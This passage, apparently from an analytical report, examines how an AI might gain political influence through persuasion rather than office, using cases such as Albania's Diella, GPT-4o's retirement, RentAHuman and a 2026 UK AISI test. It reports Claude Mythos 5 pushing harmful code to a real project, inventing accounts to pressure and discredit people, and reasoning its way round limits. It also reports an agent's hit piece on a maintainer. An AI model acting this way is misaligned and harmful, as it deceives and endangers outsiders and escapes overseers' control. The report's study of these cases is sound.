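In March 2025 the election authorities barred Georgescu from the rerun. George Simion, the leader of AUR, won 41 percent in the first round on 4 May, but Dan, then the mayor of Bucharest, beat him in the run-off on 18 May with 53.6 percent. Any backlash against the annulment was probably small, because Simion's 41 percent was only four points more than he and Georgescu had won together in 2024, when Simion took 14 percent and Georgescu 23. The annulment changed who became president but did not obviously weaken the movement it was aimed at.

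But the annulment left lasting resentment. Augustin Zegrean, a former president of the Constitutional Court, called it a black stain on the court's history in an interview published in Novacovici's *Fost președinte CCR* (2026). Mediafax's *The trial of Călin Georgescu and Horațiu Potra begins* (2026) reports that Georgescu has been on trial since September 2026 with 21 others over an alleged plan to turn protests violent. The alleged plan dates from after the annulment, so a conviction would not establish who ran the online campaign.

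### What acting across borders changes

Being abroad protected Shor and many of his helpers. Calmis's *Șor și cei 40 de complici* reports that at least 17 of the 40 accomplices Moldova put on trial fled before they were convicted. Moldova could fine a pensioner for accepting money, but it had no power over Promsvyazbank. When it suspended the licences of television stations linked to Shor, he created an online channel based in Russia. Moldova's intelligence service kept blocking the channel's websites, and the EU sanctioned one of its main presenters in July 2025.

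A foreign actor can also choose a weak target. Moldova has only 2.6 million people, so $39 million amounts to $15 per person, and few platforms will hire many moderators who understand Romanian, the official language. Romania was a harder target in most respects because it is much larger and belongs to the EU and NATO. But the first round of its presidential election had many candidates, and 23 percent of the vote was enough for first place.

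Evidence of foreign involvement gives governments a reason to use powers that would look excessive against a domestic rival. Moldova and Romania both removed popular candidates within days of a vote. The effect on voters is less clear. Moldova's governing party, PAS, presented the 2025 election as a choice between the EU and Russia and won. In Romania, talk of Russian interference did not reduce support for nationalist candidates.

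Exposure in one country can also warn others, and a simple calculation shows how much this might matter. Suppose an influence campaign targets ten countries one after another. In each it has a 20 percent chance of success, a 10 percent chance of exposure and a 70 percent chance of failing unnoticed. If exposure in one country has no effect elsewhere, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89 percent. If the first exposure ends the campaign everywhere, the chance is

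(0.2 / 0.3) × (1 − 0.7^10) ≈ 0.65.

The first factor is the chance that a success comes before an exposure, and the second is the chance that either happens within ten attempts. The probabilities are invented, but they suggest that even against a perfect warning system, such a campaign would be far more likely to succeed than one confined to a single country, which has a 20 percent chance. Success in one small country may be worth little, however.

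Real warnings are imperfect. Moldovan police described Shor's network in detail a month before Romania voted, but Georgescu's result still surprised the country. The police had warned about payments through a Russian bank, while the Romanian campaign mostly used TikTok. A political scientist interviewed in Ungureanu (2026), *Ce am văzut la anularea alegerilor a fost disperarea instituțiilor statului*, pointed out that it is still unclear what Romanian institutions knew before the vote. Warnings worked better when countries had time to act on them. Moldova rewrote its laws after 2024, and the European Commission arranged weekly meetings between platforms and civil society groups before the 2025 vote. PISM also treated the Romanian case as a lesson for Poland.

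### Would an AI count as foreign?

Election laws usually define foreign influence by where a person or their money comes from. Moldova bans campaign funding from foreign and anonymous sources. An AI system has no nationality, though its developer does. A Moldovan court might therefore treat campaign help from an American company's chatbot as a foreign donation, while the same help would be domestic in the United States. If a Moldovan downloaded an AI model and ran it on a server in Chișinău, there might be no foreign company or payment for the law to cover.

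Much of a persuading AI's work would not look like a donation. Moldovan parties must report donated services at their market value, but nobody would think to declare an aide's conversations with a chatbot. The AI could therefore act in many countries without triggering the rules that made Shor's payments illegal. It might also escape the suspicion that a foreign agent attracts, because people would see it as a tool they had chosen themselves. They could quickly become suspicious, though, if politicians began to call it American or Chinese.

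Governments would have good reasons to share evidence about such an AI. Russia gains from protecting Shor, but a state that believed the evidence would see no gain in protecting an AI that served no state's interests. Convincing governments would be hard, because intelligence services dislike revealing their sources and a rival government might take a warning as an attempt to damage its technology industry. The government of the developer's country might defend the company, and officials elsewhere who had relied on the AI's advice would have reason to keep quiet. Even allies disagreed about Romania, where the alleged culprit was a familiar adversary.

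The developer might find it easier than any government to see a pattern across countries, since it may hold records of conversations in all of them. It could also respond everywhere at once by changing or withdrawing the model. Moldova had no comparable way to stop Shor, whose network was active again within a year. Both advantages depend on the developer looking for the problem and being willing to report it, and they largely disappear if other people run copies of the model on their own computers.

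Motive would help investigators less with a misaligned AI than it did in Moldova or Romania. Shor had lost his party and faced prison at home, and Russia wanted to keep Moldova out of the EU. Journalists have since traced some of his money to companies connected to the Russian billionaire Roman Abramovich, according to NewsMaker's *Как Илан Шор стал незаменимым человеком для Кремля* (2026). The possible sponsors in Romania, whether the Kremlin, a rich supporter or a careless rival party, also had recognizable interests. Investigators who found traces of an AI's influence would naturally look for a similar person or state behind it. They might accuse the wrong one, or stop looking once they found a person who did benefit.

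## Albania's AI minister and the leaders who consult chatbots

In September 2025, Albania's government introduced an AI system, Diella, and called it a minister. Its job was to oversee public procurement, the state's purchases of goods and services. A month earlier, Swedish Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson had said that he often asked chatbots for a second opinion. Nobody has shown that any of these systems was pursuing goals of its own, so neither case counts as one of misaligned AI. But because Diella had a title and Kristersson's chatbots had none, comparing them helps to test the claim that an AI need not seek formal authority to gain influence.

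### What Diella does

Diella, whose name means "sun", began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the website where Albanians apply for public services. The National Agency for Information Society, known as AKSHI, developed it with Microsoft, which supplied language models from OpenAI. The chatbot directed people to the right service, while the website's existing software produced the documents. A later version added a voice and an animated woman in traditional dress.

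When Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as a minister, he said it would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism, and promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption" (Tirana Times, 2025). The promise addressed a real problem. Channels TV reported that the mayor of Tirana, once a close associate of Rama, was in pretrial detention on suspicion of corruption in awarding public contracts.

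Diella's work has remained much more modest. In January 2026, Jakes reported in the *New York Times* that it helped people apply for services online, which removed some opportunities for officials to demand bribes, and that it would soon summarize bids for government contracts and assess which bidder was best qualified. In August, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported that the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders. In November, Gazeta Telegraf's *Diella ju ndihmon hap pas hapi* reported that Rama was promoting Diella as a way to get help finding services and filling in forms. The same month, 24 Orë's *Më pak burokraci”- Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve* reported that the government had released a video in which the avatar presented a new model of centralized procurement. Presenting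 a reform is a spokesperson's job and gives Diella no say over who wins a contract.

Jakes wrote that nobody can measure how much corruption Diella has prevented. She also cited experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations who had concluded in December 2025 that Diella made procurement decisions more efficient and impartial. Their conclusion is hard to reconcile with Jakes's report, a month later, that Diella could not yet summarize bids.

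Rama's description of the project has also changed. At the United Nations in September 2026, he said he had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). In November he called it a servant that takes on part of the administration's work, in remarks quoted in Gazeta Telegraf's *Rama*. He appeared with Adea Pirdeni, the human minister responsible for public administration.

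### Who is legally responsible

The decree that appointed Albania's sixteen-member cabinet made Rama responsible for the "establishment and functioning of the virtual minister", according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). The decree did not name Diella or give it any legal authority.

DW reads Article 100 of Albania's constitution as requiring every member of the Council of Ministers to be a natural person, who can deliberate, vote and bear responsibility. Article 103 implies the same, since it allows only people eligible for election to parliament to become ministers. The lawyer Sokol Hazizaj told DW that an "AI minister" has no basis in the constitution because a minister is accountable to citizens, which an algorithm cannot be. The government's position is defensible if "minister" is only a nickname for software that Rama runs, but then the software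 has no ministerial powers and a person must sign anything that binds the state.

The opposition leader Sali Berisha, who has himself faced corruption accusations, asked, "Who will control Diella?" Rama controls it by decree, and AKSHI's staff control it in daily practice. Besmir Semanaj, an IT specialist, told DW in October 2025 that Diella was "just a chatbot" and that the public did not know what data it relied on.

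A commentary in European Western Balkans (2025) called the AI minister an extension of Rama's authoritarian style of leadership and said the ruling party had captured nearly all of Albania's state institutions. If Diella begins to assess bids, officials could adjust its instructions to favour a company and then present the result as impartial, which would give their decision more legitimacy than it deserved. This would help an elected leader who is dismantling democracy, even if the AI had no goals of its own.

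### How the opposition and the courts responded

On 18 September 2025 Rama gave Diella the floor in parliament, and the screens showed a video in which the avatar recited, "I may not be human, but I am constitutional." Opposition members banged on their desks and walked out, and the speaker ended the session after 25 minutes. The governing Socialists approved the new government's programme without the usual debate. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, told DW that Rama had used the avatar to distract the opposition, which argued about Diella instead of the government's legitimacy or plans.

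Berisha's Democratic Party announced that it would challenge both the president's decree and a change to parliament's rules, which only the majority had supported, in the Constitutional Court, according to Periskopi's *Berisha sends “Dielle” to Constitutional*. Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama’s new cabinet and virtual minister* also reported objections to the prime minister's direct responsibility for the system. Diella's ministerial title gave opponents a decree to contest and a person to hold responsible, and they would have neither against a hidden AI. But it did not give them a quick remedy, as Albanian media were still calling Diella a minister more than a year later.

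The actor Anila Bisha brought another case, over Diella's face. She had lent her likeness and voice to the assistant on e-Albania under an agreement that ran until December 2025. She told AP she had never imagined the government would use her image so prominently. In February 2026 an administrative court refused to suspend the use of her image while her legal challenge continued. Her lawyer said they would seek €1 million in damages, according to NDTV's *The Woman Fighting To Reclaim Her Face From Albania's 'AI Minister'*. A government spokeswoman called the lawsuit "nonsense".

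### The investigation of Diella's makers

In December 2025 AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, were put under house arrest. Anti-corruption prosecutors suspected them of belonging to a criminal group that had systematically manipulated the agency's tenders, the Tirana Times reported. By August 2026 they had been charged but not indicted, and courts had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles and money, according to IntelliNews. Prosecutors say officials received some bribes as cash hidden in wine boxes.

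Karçanaj was still under investigation on 12 October, though by then she only had to report to the authorities, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*. In November Vlora Hyseni, a former head of the state intelligence service, faced two further charges. Investigators suspect that she gave information and support to Ergys Agasi, one of the group's alleged leaders, and that companies linked to him paid €500,000 in return to a business linked to one of her brothers, according to Albanian Daily News' *Former Albanian Intelligence Chief Faces Two Additional Charges in AKSHI Investigation* (2026).

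Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders. Still, the case exposes a weakness in Rama's original argument, because the people who choose the software's instructions and data can take bribes even if the software cannot. Andi Hoxhaj, an expert on the Western Balkans at King's College London, took a kinder view, telling Jakes that the government had not interfered in the investigation and that the accusations had become public.

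Investigators have had ordinary evidence, such as bank transfers and phones. If Diella had slanted an assessment on its own, they would have had to examine its records and instructions instead, and AKSHI, the agency under suspicion, maintains the system.

### Leaders who ask chatbots for advice

Kristersson told the Swedish business newspaper *Dagens industri* in August 2025 that he used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat quite often, "if for nothing else than for a second opinion". He said he might ask them what others had done, or whether the government should think the complete opposite.

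The newspaper *Aftonbladet* accused Kristersson of falling for the "AI psychosis" of technology oligarchs. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, objected that chatbots reflect the views of the people who build them and that relying on them for simple tasks could lead to overconfidence. "We didn't vote for ChatGPT," she said. Kristersson's spokesman replied that the prime minister gave the chatbots no sensitive information and used them only for rough guidance.

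Dignum's remark applies to every adviser a prime minister has, and Swedish voters could still hold Kristersson responsible for his decisions at the election due in September 2026. Her point about overconfidence is harder to answer. A human adviser has a known career and loyalties, and can be fired for bad advice. Kristersson could stop using a chatbot, but he could not easily find out why it had recommended one policy over another.

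Other officeholders have used chatbots for tasks ranging from background reading to drafting law:

- **A British minister.** In March 2025 *New Scientist* published ChatGPT records that it had obtained from the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, under freedom of information law. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on.
- **Two American judges.** In October 2025 the federal judges Julien Neals and Henry Wingate told Senator Chuck Grassley that their staff had used AI to prepare rulings that contained serious errors. An intern had used ChatGPT for Neals, and a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, for Wingate. Both judges withdrew the faulty rulings.
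- **A Brazilian city council.** In 2023 the council of Porto Alegre unanimously passed an ordinance on stolen water meters that ChatGPT had written. Councillor Ramiro Rosário had submitted the draft unchanged and told his colleagues only afterwards.

In a UNESCO survey of people working in the justice systems of 96 countries, published in 2024, 44 percent had used AI tools such as ChatGPT for their work, but only 9 percent had received guidelines or training from their organization. The respondents included prosecutors and lawyers as well as judges, so the figure does not show how many judges use chatbots. It also doesn't measure how many decisions chatbots have affected. Chatbot use often becomes public only when an official mentions it, a journalist requests the records or a mistake reveals it.

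### Does advice change decisions?

Evidence from older, simpler systems suggests that officials do not automatically follow software. In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a computed risk score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial, but left them the legal power to decide. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that judges changed how they set bail, but releases rose only slightly and the changes faded as judges returned to their old habits.

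In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people defer to an algorithm more than to a human expert. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants, and found no general tendency to defer more to the algorithm.

A modern chatbot could have more influence than a risk score because it can answer objections and explain its recommendation in terms an official finds convincing. It also helps earlier in the process. A Kentucky judge saw the score alongside an existing case, whereas Rosário's colleagues voted on a text that a chatbot had written. They might have passed the same rule if a person had drafted it, so the unanimous vote does not show that ChatGPT changed the outcome. Similarly, AI-generated errors got into the two American rulings, but either judge might have ruled the same way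 without them.

### Deciding, shaping the options and becoming hard to drop

The AI did not make the binding decision in any of these cases. The council passed the ordinance, the judges issued the rulings, and Albania's decree made Rama responsible for Diella. Even with a title like Diella's, an AI that gains power by persuasion would still need officials to make such decisions.

Shaping the options requires much less authority. Suppose 40 companies bid for a contract, and an official has time to read only five bids in full. If software chooses the five, the official still makes a real choice, but 35 companies have already lost. Now suppose the software has wrongly excluded one strong bid. An official who reads two of the rejected bids at random has a chance of 2/35, or about 6 percent, of coming across it. If the same thing happens in 20 tenders, the chance of finding at least one such bid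 is

1 − (33/35)^20 ≈ 0.69.

Regular spot checks could thus catch a persistent bias that a single check would probably miss, if the official recognizes a strong bid and does not dismiss its exclusion as a mistake. Losing companies could also catch bias, because they know their own bids and can appeal. Albanian prosecutors suspect that the alleged criminal group had a businessman kidnapped and threatened with death to make him withdraw appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. An AI that relied on persuasion would have to talk such companies out of appealing, or give reasons that satisfied whoever heard the appeals.

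An AI could also gain influence by becoming too useful to drop, even if it never made or slanted a decision. Such dependence is central to the argument for "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose control little by little as they hand more work to AI. Diella does not seem to have reached that point. Albanians depend heavily on e-Albania, but the website worked before the chatbot existed. The main obstacle to withdrawing Diella is probably political, because Rama has presented it to the world as his achievement. Kristersson could easily have stopped consulting chatbots. An office that had replaced its researchers with AI would find it harder, because it would first have to hire and train people to do the work.

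### What advice cannot do

Nobody has a duty to obey advice. Ignoring Bidzina Ivanishvili could end a Georgian official's career, but Kristersson could ignore a chatbot without consequences. That freedom means little, however, once an official stops checking the advice.

A prime minister also hears competing advice from ministers, civil servants, party colleagues and lobbyists, many of whom will object to a proposal that harms them. Their objections offer less protection if they all consult the same AI system. Suppose a system has a 20 percent chance of giving slanted advice on a particular question. If three advisers use three systems that fail independently at that rate, the chance that all three receive slanted advice is 0.2^3, or 0.8 percent. If they all use one system and its slant reaches each of them, the chance is 20 percent, and their agreement would make the advice look more reliable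 than it was.

Albania may test this on a larger scale. In October 2025 Rama announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 digital assistants, one for each Socialist member of parliament. The wording was a joke, but the proposal is serious because 83 members are a majority of the 140-seat chamber. Members could still ignore their assistants, and party discipline already makes them vote alike. But a flaw shared by the assistants could affect the whole majority at once, even though no assistant would hold a seat.

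The two cases support a limited version of the claim that an AI need not seek formal authority. Diella's title drew protests, constitutional objections and journalists' questions, but gave it no power to award a contract. Chatbots without a title helped write an ordinance and court rulings before most of the people affected knew that chatbots had been used. An AI that gains power by persuasion would therefore benefit more from an official's trust than from a post of its own, as long as that trust lasted.

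## Three cases of AI systems and human helpers: GPT-4o, RentAHuman and a 2026 UK test

An official who trusts an AI's advice can sign a decree, but governing also takes people to build support and carry out orders. An elected leader who dismantles democracy has a party and a bureaucracy to do this. An AI that relies on persuasion has neither and would have to find substitutes. Three cases from 2025 and 2026 suggest what these might be. ChatGPT users campaigned to save GPT-4o, the website RentAHuman let AI agents hire strangers for small jobs, and in a 2026 UK test an AI invented people to support it. Nobody has shown that any of these AI systems was seeking political power.

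### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to an older model, GPT-4o. Thousands of people protested within hours. Many wrote about GPT-4o as a friend or colleague, and one student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option within days.

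*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #Keep4o on the social network X between 6 and 14 August. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 percent described depending on it for work. Some posts did both. More than half fitted none of the study's ten categories.

Lai also looked at how often people framed their complaint as a matter of rights, such as a right to choose or to have a say. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7 percent used this framing, compared with 14.9 percent of other posts. The share was 51.6 percent among the 31 posts with the strongest language, such as "forced" or "imposed", but that is only 16 posts, and Lai treats the result as suggestive. Posts about losing choice were not clearly more likely than others to express grief.

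These are associations, so they cannot prove that the abrupt removal caused the protest, but the abruptness would have made protest easier to organize. Everyone lost the model at about the same time, and users could see from the hashtag that others objected too. If OpenAI had changed GPT-4o a little every week, users would have had no obvious moment to complain. Opponents of a leader who weakens a court one law at a time have much the same problem.

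The 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts, and Lai kept posts from organizations and automated accounts in the sample. People who did not mind the change had little reason to post, and those who posted may have exaggerated their feelings for an audience. The study therefore describes what campaigners said, but cannot show how common their feelings were among ChatGPT's users.

There is no evidence that GPT-4o sought this support. People liked how it talked to them and defended it on their own initiative, so a misaligned AI could gain defenders in the same way without planning to. However, the campaigners wanted to keep using a product, and they did not offer to take instructions from it or help it influence anyone else.

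### Why OpenAI retired the model anyway

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Users petitioned against the decision, but the company went ahead. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had restored the model in 2025 because some paying customers preferred its warmth and needed more time to move their work, especially creative work. The company had since improved the personality of its newer models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and given users more control over tone. Only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

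For every 100 million daily users, 0.1 percent is 100,000 people. That is enough for a noisy protest but probably too few to worry a company about its income. OpenAI had also influenced the figure by making newer models the default, since many people never change defaults.

The improvements to the newer models probably divided GPT-4o's supporters. People who wanted a warmer chatbot could now have one, so only those attached to GPT-4o itself still had a strong reason to protest. Lai quotes one such user, who named their companion Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui". Similarly, a political party can weaken a rival by adopting its most popular policies.

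GPT-5, whose release had started the protests, left ChatGPT on the same day as GPT-4o, only six months after it had arrived.

### What the owner can withdraw

Like GPT-4o, Hugo Chávez returned within days of his removal in 2002, but he could then purge the military. GPT-4o had no comparable power over OpenAI's staff, and OpenAI needed no vote or court ruling to withdraw it a second time. A party can also drop its leader, but the leader can found another party, as Giorgi Gakharia did in Georgia. A withdrawn model can continue only if somebody else runs a copy of it.

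An owner's power to withdraw a model has limits. OpenAI initially left GPT-4o available to software developers who had built it into their products, and a company that has published a model for anyone to download cannot recall the copies. The owner must also be willing to withdraw the model. The protest of August 2025 delayed GPT-4o's removal by six months, and a ministry that relied on a model for its daily work would have a stronger case for delay than users who were emotionally attached to one.

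Frequent replacement is a further obstacle for an AI that copied the slow method of elected leaders. Viktor Orbán governed for sixteen years. If a company replaced its model every six months, 32 models would follow one another in that time. Suppose that each had a 90 percent chance of sharing the goals of the one before it. The chance that the original goals would survive all 31 handovers is

0.9^31 ≈ 0.04,

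or about 4 percent. The figure of 90 percent is invented, and the real chance could be much higher if the company's training methods produced the same flaw in every model. A faster plan would also face fewer handovers. But a politician can normally expect to want much the same things next year, and a model cannot count on its successor to do so.

Users' trust may be more likely to carry over to a new model than the old model's goals are. OpenAI said that most usage had moved to GPT-5.2 by January 2026. Officials who were used to asking ChatGPT for advice could keep asking it, perhaps without noticing which model answered.

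### Hiring strangers through RentAHuman

GPT-4o's users chose for themselves what to say and do on its behalf. Paying people gives an employer more control. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) advertise jobs for people. Within two weeks it reported 539,000 registered workers.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined the 303 job offers publicly visible on 20 February. Of these, 204 came through the ordinary website and 99, about a third, through channels built for software.

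The use of an automated channel does not prove that an autonomous AI posted the job. A person can write a program to post offers, or tell an AI assistant exactly what to advertise. Mehta and Deshkumar found signs of automation. One account posted 20 offers, typically 28 seconds apart, and several accounts reused nearly identical texts. But any software involved may have been closely following a person's instructions.

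The evidence that some AI agents went beyond their owners' wishes is only suggestive. An account called "Cursor Agent", apparently a coding assistant, advertised seven software and design jobs, and it is unclear whether its user knew. The count could also be too low, because software that operates the website as a person would looks the same in these data as a human user.

The site labelled the employer "human" in 300 of the 303 offers, including all 99 that came through automated channels, so workers could not tell whether a person had hired them. Anyone who did a job for an AI this way would have been its unwitting proxy.

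The median pay was $25 per worker, excluding two joke offers of about a million dollars each. One advertiser wanted photographs of a glacier, and another offered $90 for the design of a robot body. Several offers were for phoning a public library and reporting what the worker learned. Others were plainly dishonest. One employer offered $60 an hour for impersonating another person in job interviews, and some offers paid $1 for following a social media account, with room for up to 500 workers.

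Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven simple screening rules, which flagged 52 of the offers, one of them wrongly. A marketplace could therefore catch the crudest abuse with little effort, although a careful employer could reword an offer to avoid the rules.

Employers seem to have filled very few of the places they advertised. The 303 offers had room for 12,049 workers. The study's figures for filled places are inconsistent, but one table gives 0.8 percent, and the highest count, 295, is 2.4 percent. Employers had marked 37 offers as completed, but 35 of those recorded no hired worker.

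Some people may have worked without being paid. One of the two researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it and sent proof, but the employer neither accepted the application nor paid. One trial is not enough to tell how common this is. The data also cover only the site's first two weeks, when many people were probably trying it out.

### What $25 can and cannot buy

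Hired strangers can supply things an AI lacks, such as a body, a legal identity and a presence at a particular address. But they can't replace a bureaucracy. A civil servant has a continuing job, colleagues to learn from and, often, the authority to approve things, while a person paid $25 to photograph a building has none of these.

Strangers are also unreliable, and hiring more of them solves that problem only by creating another. Suppose a plan consists of ten small jobs, and a hired worker does each one properly with probability 0.7. The chance that one worker per job completes the whole plan is 0.7^10, or about 3 percent. If the AI hires three people for each job and needs only one of them to succeed, the chance rises to

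(1 − 0.3^3)^10 ≈ 0.76.

At $25 each, the thirty workers cost $750, compared with $250 for ten. If each worker has a 1 percent chance of reporting something odd, the chance of at least one report rises from about 10 percent to 26 percent. These probabilities are made up, and an unwitting worker might not report anything useful. Vladimiro Montesinos faced a similar trade-off in Peru, where each person he bribed helped him but also put him at risk.

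The payments could also leave a trail. On RentAHuman, a third party holds the payment in escrow until the worker finishes the job, so investigators could start with the account that paid.

### Invented supporters in a UK test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026 it ran a cybersecurity exercise in which models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a small network that AISI had built. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations outside the test.

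Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that nine of the 43 runs involving Mythos 5 were affected, or about one in five. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort, so they were not 19 independent incidents.

In that effort, Mythos 5 submitted harmful code to an open-source software project unrelated to the test. It then created several false identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, posted a warning. Two accounts replied, arguing in detail that he was wrong, according to a Reuters report carried by Carrier Management (2026). SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos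 5 agent* reports that the agent used a separate invented account to discredit him.

Demir did not back down, and the maintainer refused the code. Demir told Reuters he had thought his opponent was human "because it was clearly lying to me". AISI found no resulting harm but said the margin between failure and success had been narrow in several cases.

For the test, AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. It regarded neither step as exceptional for such tests at the time. In some runs, faulty instructions also prohibited the intended solution. Anthropic said this made the task very difficult or even impossible to solve within the rules, according to *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026). The faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation, because Mythos 5 also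 broke the limits in some runs where it had what it needed.

Nobody was watching for this behaviour as it happened. AISI's security team noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and contained the incident within about an hour. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that nobody should run such tests without monitoring. The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn called the experiment reasonable practice but agreed that it should have been monitored.

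Mythos 5 was trying to finish an exercise, as AISI had told it to, rather than gain power. Neither AISI nor Anthropic wanted it to deceive strangers, and Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment". The incident is evidence that an AI may invent supporters when they seem useful for a task, but it does not show that an AI would choose political goals.

### Why the invented supporters failed

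False supporters can work because people often judge a claim by how many others accept it. Suppose the maintainer first thinks it equally likely that the code is harmful or safe, and that honest reviewers are right four times out of five. Demir's warning makes the odds 4 to 1 that the code is harmful, or 80 percent. If two more honest reviewers call it safe, each divides the odds by four:

4 × ¼ × ¼ = ¼.

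The maintainer would then put the chance of harm at only 20 percent. But if the submitter of the code controls both accounts, their opinions are not evidence, and the estimate should stay at 80 percent. A maintainer who mistakes the two accounts for real, independent people will therefore probably accept code that had seemed likely to be harmful.

In this case people could examine the code. A member of the public, evidently Demir, had opened it in an isolated environment where it could do no damage, and his findings counted for more than the number of accounts on each side. An official who has received hundreds of messages in favour of a new law has no equally decisive test, although the official can ask the senders to prove who they are or to attend a hearing.

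Fake supporters could also worsen the coordination problem, because an official who objects to a measure may stay silent after seeing what look like many colleagues or citizens approve it.

A single voice is easier to resist, even when it is hostile. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular program for drawing graphs, describes rejecting an AI agent's code in February 2026 under a rule that a person who understands each contribution must be involved in it. The agent then published an article attacking his character. Its owner was unknown at first but later came forward. The maintainer knew that his critic was an AI, and because the attack was open, he could answer it in public.

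### AISI's October follow-up

In October AISI and Anthropic each published a further analysis. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation without internet access. During a long task, the model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added to this summary up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

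After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the limits of the test. But even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples. Asking an AI what it considers wrong may therefore reveal little about what it will do partway through a long task. An official who questioned a chatbot about its honesty could receive the right answers and still get manipulative advice.

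Järviniemi and colleagues also found that Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for treating the maintainer as part of the simulation. For example, the model inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who used such an assistant would have the same file. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the likely motive was to complete the task, but they had little information about the model's training to check this against.

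The researchers then ran eight models through 100 other simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60 percent of samples and GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, in 32 percent. Two models did so in 7 or 8 percent, and the other four in 1 percent or less. When Mythos 5 did not try, its written reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, while the reasoning of several other models was mostly that an attack would be harmful or out of bounds.

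Anthropic's newer models attacked much less often, but they also suspected an alignment test more often. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from caution during a test. GPT-6 Astra is also hard to judge, because in 89 percent of samples it stated that the results it was receiving were fabricated. All the exercises concerned cybersecurity, so they may not predict how these models would behave as political advisers.

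When it published the follow-up, AISI (2026) said that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. Governments cannot isolate politics from an AI adviser, because its advice is useful only if people outside the test can act on it.

### Volunteers, hired strangers and invented people

A party can also exclude members who disobey it, and a bureaucracy can discipline its staff. None of the three substitutes gives an AI that kind of control over people who keep working for it:

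| | What they can do | How long they last | How they fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A party** | Win votes, fill offices, defend a leader | Often decades | Voters reject it, or members defect |
| **A bureaucracy** | Carry out legal decisions every day | Usually longer than any government | Officials refuse, delay or leak |
| **Volunteers** | Petition, vote and praise an AI in public | As long as they stay attached to it | A successor satisfies most of them, or the owner ignores them |
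| **Hired strangers** | Make a call, a delivery or a photograph | Usually one job | They do the job badly, fail to appear or report it |
| **Invented people** | Make support look larger and objectors feel alone | Until somebody checks who they are | One exposure makes the others suspect |

Volunteers come closest to a political party because they are real citizens. Some might already hold public office and could use its powers for an AI they trusted. But they would have their own opinions about what was good for the AI, and it would risk revealing its aims if it tried to direct them.

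Invented people are easier to control because they have no opinions, and an AI can easily make more of them. In the British test, one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. But invented people can't vote or sign a permit, and exposing them could also harm the AI's real supporters, because once a few accounts turned out to be false, a government could dismiss the rest of the campaign as false too.

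An AI could combine the substitutes to cover some of these weaknesses. For example, it could hire strangers to add real names and faces to a campaign started by invented people. Some offers on RentAHuman paid $1 for following an account. At that rate, hiring 381 people, as many as the accounts in Lai's study, would cost $381 if they all did the work. Online numbers are therefore weak evidence of public support. Péter Magyar's village rallies in Hungary were much harder to imitate, because people there could recognize their neighbours.

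## Experiments on how well AI persuades

Volunteers and hired strangers don't have to obey an AI that holds no office, so it has to persuade them. Since 2025, researchers have run several large experiments on how much a conversation with an AI changes people's opinions, and whether a skilled person would be more persuasive.

### AI against human experts

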